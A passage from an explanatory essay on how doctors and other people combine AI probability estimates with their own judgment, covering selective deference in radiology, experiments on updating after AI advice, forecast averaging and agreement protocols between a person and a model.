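This policy works better than letting everyone use the AI as they see fit, even though it uses both of the responses that partial deference was supposed to avoid. For some patients the hospital adopts the AI's answer whatever a radiologist would have thought, and for most of the others the radiologist never learns the AI's probability.

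Part of the reason is that the same evidence shifts a probability near 0 or 1 less than one in the middle. Suppose a patient's clinical history has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI's probability was 0.01, the history raises it to only 0.04, which would rarely change a decision. If it was 0.30, the history raises it to 0.63. A hospital therefore loses little by ignoring what a radiologist knows when the AI's probability is near 0 or 1, but it loses a lot when the probability is closer to the middle.

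The policy suits these radiologists and this 2019 classifier. Bayesian radiologists would need a different policy, under which they would see the AI's probability for every X-ray they read, and the hospital would involve them far more often once a missed case cost more than $100. Radiologists might also change how they work if they knew they were getting only the difficult patients. The calculation also treats one condition at a time, while an X-ray might be easy to read for one condition and hard for another.

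### What people do with a bare recommendation

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to an AI that gives a verdict without a probability, as many AI systems do. They showed 377 US residents photographs of 160 people, half of them over 21. Participants gave the probability that each person was over 21, read a message such as "More likely Over 21" from an AI assistant, and could then change their answer. A random draw decided which of a participant's answers counted towards a bonus, under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

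The AI classified 76.3% of the faces correctly. If we count a probability above 0.5 as a guess of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. They would have done better to copy the AI every time, and 91% of them were still less accurate than the AI after the advice.

Participants left their answer unchanged in 79% of rounds. How much they changed it on average depended heavily on their starting answer. For comparison, the last column gives the result of applying Bayes' rule to the AI's actual record, treating its errors as independent of the participant's. The AI recommended "over" for 82.5% of the people over 21 and 30% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 2.75 for "over" and 0.25 for "under".

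| Average first answer | AI's recommendation | Average final answer | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over 21 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| About 0.45 | Over 21 | About 0.53 | 0.69 |
| About 0.55 | Under 21 | About 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.976 | Under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

People who were nearly certain changed their probabilities much more than Bayes' rule implies when the AI gave the opposite answer, while people who were unsure changed theirs much less than it implies. The large changes may have been more sensible than they seem, because someone who gives a probability of 0.025 when judging a stranger's face is probably overconfident, and the AI's disagreement is a good reason to reconsider. The small changes are harder to defend, because unsure people have the most to gain from advice.

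Participants hardly responded when the AI agreed with them. An "over 21" recommendation had almost no effect on the average answer when their own probability was above about 0.62, although someone at 0.70 should go to about 0.87 if the AI's errors are independent of theirs. Kovach and colleagues found that a simple threshold model predicted the average answers well. In this model, people take "more likely over 21" to mean that their probability should be at least 0.5. If it already is, they don't change it. Otherwise they move about 56% of the way to 0.5, so 0.10 becomes 0.32. The model captured 91% of the predictable variation in the answers, compared with 42% for a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights like those in the radiology study. But the adjustable Bayesian version described about a third of individuals better than a more flexible version of the threshold model did.

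The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, and repeated its success rates for each age group with every recommendation. These participants changed their answers in much the same way as the rest, so disclosing the AI's record did little to reduce underweighting here. Participants who had not seen the figures guessed on average that the AI was right 67% of the time, so they had not assumed that it was useless.

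### Learning how good an AI is

Nobody told participants in the face experiment whether their answers were right. Doctors often do find out whether they were right, and could learn from this how much weight an AI deserves. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people learn this way, using 240 participants and three tasks. They scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about the content of pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round they either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

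Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. From these replies the researchers worked out how firmly each person held their initial opinion. Suppose someone starts at 60%, and holds that opinion as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. After a correct answer, a Bayesian would move up by

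(1 − 0.60) / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.036,

to 63.6%. Participants moved in the right direction but, on average, only about half as far as this. The benchmark comes from their own predictions, so the shortfall can't be explained by their having been more stubborn from the start.

Opinions of the AI also carried over between tasks. Someone whose estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher than another person's started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, since the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict for real AI systems, where good performance on one task is often some evidence of good performance on another. But in this experiment the carryover was misleading, because a person who moved from pictures to grammar could begin with too much confidence in an AI that would be wrong seven times out of ten.

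Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. So if a hospital lets individual doctors decide when to defer, their choices will depend on opinions about the AI and themselves that change slowly and may have been formed on a different kind of case.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality didn't change.

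It is difficult to tell whether this growing acceptance made the diagnoses more accurate. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologists nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the later scans. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### Letting a formula do the combining

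A person's opinion can be useful even if that person is bad at combining it with the AI's. In the radiology experiment, a formula that combined the radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone. Accuracy here is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a patient without it, which was 0.88 for the formula and 0.85 for the AI.

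Forecasting provides similar evidence. According to its developers' 2025 report, AIA Forecaster did worse than the prices on busy prediction markets, which reflect the bets of many people, but combining the two did better than either alone. The best AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals, so combining their forecasts should beat either alone if they make different mistakes. The spring 2026 Metaculus contest gives some sign that they do, since professionals and bots each won many of the shared questions.

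This advantage will shrink if AI forecasters continue to improve. Suppose an AI has a Brier score of A and a person has a worse score of H, and neither is biased. An average that gives the person some weight can beat the AI only if the correlation between their errors is below

√(A / H).

If the AI scores 0.08 and the person 0.10, the limit on the correlation between their errors is 0.89. If the AI improves to 0.04 and the person doesn't improve, the limit falls to 0.63. Forecasters' errors are usually quite strongly correlated, because when something unlikely happens, almost everyone who gave it a low probability does badly. So as the AI improves, the best fixed weight for the person's forecast may fall to zero, although someone who knows a specific fact that the AI doesn't could still improve on its forecast.

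These results are about formulas, so they don't show that a professional who revises an AI's forecast by judgment will do better than the AI.

### Exchanging estimates until they agree

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which a person and a model take turns giving probabilities, whereas a formula with two inputs uses each opinion only once. For each patient, the model gives a probability, the person replies with theirs, and the model revises its figure in response. They continue until their latest figures are within some small distance of each other. Neither has to describe any evidence. Both then learn the outcome and move on to the next patient.

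In the earlier example, an AI gives 1,000 patients a probability of 0.20, and only the doctor knows which of them have a family history. Some patients' scans in the AI's records have a pattern that means little by itself but makes a family history much more worrying. The doctor and the AI stop when their probabilities are within 0.1 of each other.

| Patients | Number | Ill | AI's first figure | Doctor's reply | AI's second figure |
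|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family history and pattern | 80 | 64 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Family history, no pattern | 120 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| No family history | 800 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.125 | None needed |

The doctor can't see why the scan matters and never mentions the family history. The doctor's reply of 0.50 is enough for the AI to tell high-risk patients from the rest, and the doctor then accepts the AI's second figure. The Brier score falls from 0.160 for the AI's first figures to 0.138 after the doctor's replies and 0.126 at the end. The same exchange would also help the amateur detective, who had found a clue but didn't know how it fitted with the police file.

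The method works if both sides meet a condition that Collina and colleagues call conversation calibration. Of the patients for whom the doctor replies 0.50 after the AI has given 0.20, for example, half must be ill. The share of ill patients must match the reply in the same way for every other pair of figures, in every round, whether the doctor or the AI is replying. This condition is weaker than being Bayesian because it depends only on the latest two figures, not on the whole conversation.

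A short argument shows why they must nearly agree before long. If a reply is calibrated in this way, its average squared error is lower than that of the figure it answers, by exactly the average squared distance between the two. Suppose that a tenth of patients are still in dispute after a given number of rounds, by more than 0.1 each time. Every one of those rounds must then have reduced the average squared error by at least 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. Since the error starts at 1 at most and can't go below 0, this can happen at most 1,000 times. In general, for all but a share δ of cases, they agree to within ε after at most

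1 / (ε² × δ)

rounds. A thousand rounds is no use to a busy doctor, but this is a guarantee for the worst case, and the example above needed four. In another version, the two exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. The corresponding limit is 1 / (ε × δ), or 100 rounds, where ε now measures how much worse one action is than another on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even when the condition holds, the proof guarantees more accurate probabilities only to the extent that the doctor and the AI disagreed along the way. Suppose a disease occurs in people who have exactly one of two genes, and half of all people have each gene, independently. The doctor knows whether the patient has the first gene, and the AI knows whether the patient has the second. Both give a probability of 0.50, so they agree immediately and stop, although they could have been certain if they had combined what they knew.

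The doctor's calibration is the harder requirement to meet. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any model approximately conversation-calibrated, given enough past cases with known outcomes. No algorithm does this for people, and the experiments suggest that they fall short. If a doctor met the condition, their Brier score after hearing the AI's probability would be at least as good as the AI's. For recommended actions, the corresponding condition implies that a person who has heard the AI's advice makes decisions at least as good as the AI's. Participants judging faces remained much less accurate than the AI after hearing its advice. The method assumes feedback, which these participants did not get, but the participants who did get feedback on an AI's answers learned from it at only half the proper rate.

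### Better displays or selective deference

These results could mean that people need better help combining probabilities. Or they could mean that people should stop trying, and that hospitals should give some cases to the AI and the rest to doctors.

Better help with using AI probabilities could make people much more accurate. Radiologists would have cut their average error by about a third if they had used the AI correctly. But the most familiar kinds of help have not been enough. The radiologists had read about the AI's performance and studied its output for 50 example patients, and half of the people judging faces saw the AI's success rates in every round.

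Those figures may have been the wrong ones to show. A radiologist whose own probability is 0.50 and who sees an AI report of 0.30 needs to know how often patients had the condition when a radiologist gave about 0.50 and the AI gave about 0.30, rather than how accurate the AI is overall. Kovach and colleagues likewise suggest telling people how informative the AI is in the case at hand, and how its prediction depends on evidence they already have. A hospital with good records could ask for the radiologist's probability first and then display that frequency. None of these experiments tested such a display.

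If the displayed frequency came from enough patients, the radiologist would usually do best to adopt it. They would then be deferring only partly to the AI, since their own opinion affected the result, but almost completely to the hospital's formula. The radiologist would have no difficult calculation to do, but they might learn to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the formula gives their opinion too little weight could enter 0.90 instead of 0.70, and the frequencies would gradually stop being correct.

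For now, selective deference has better evidence behind it than showing radiologists the AI's probabilities and letting them decide how to use them. It is also easy to follow, and it works even if people never learn to combine probabilities. But it ignores what the doctor knows about every patient it assigns to the AI. That matters little if the AI's very low probabilities are reliable, but a hospital needs thousands of patients to check them. A patient with an alarming symptom that nobody recorded could get a probability of 0.01 and never reach a doctor who would have noticed the symptom.

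Both approaches depend on records of similar cases. For common conditions, a hospital could randomly assign patients to selective deference, to a display of combined frequencies, or to doctors who use the AI as they like, and compare the results. For a disease with only three recorded cases, the hospital has too little data to calculate useful frequencies or set a rule for when to defer, so the doctor has to judge how much weight to give the AI's probability.
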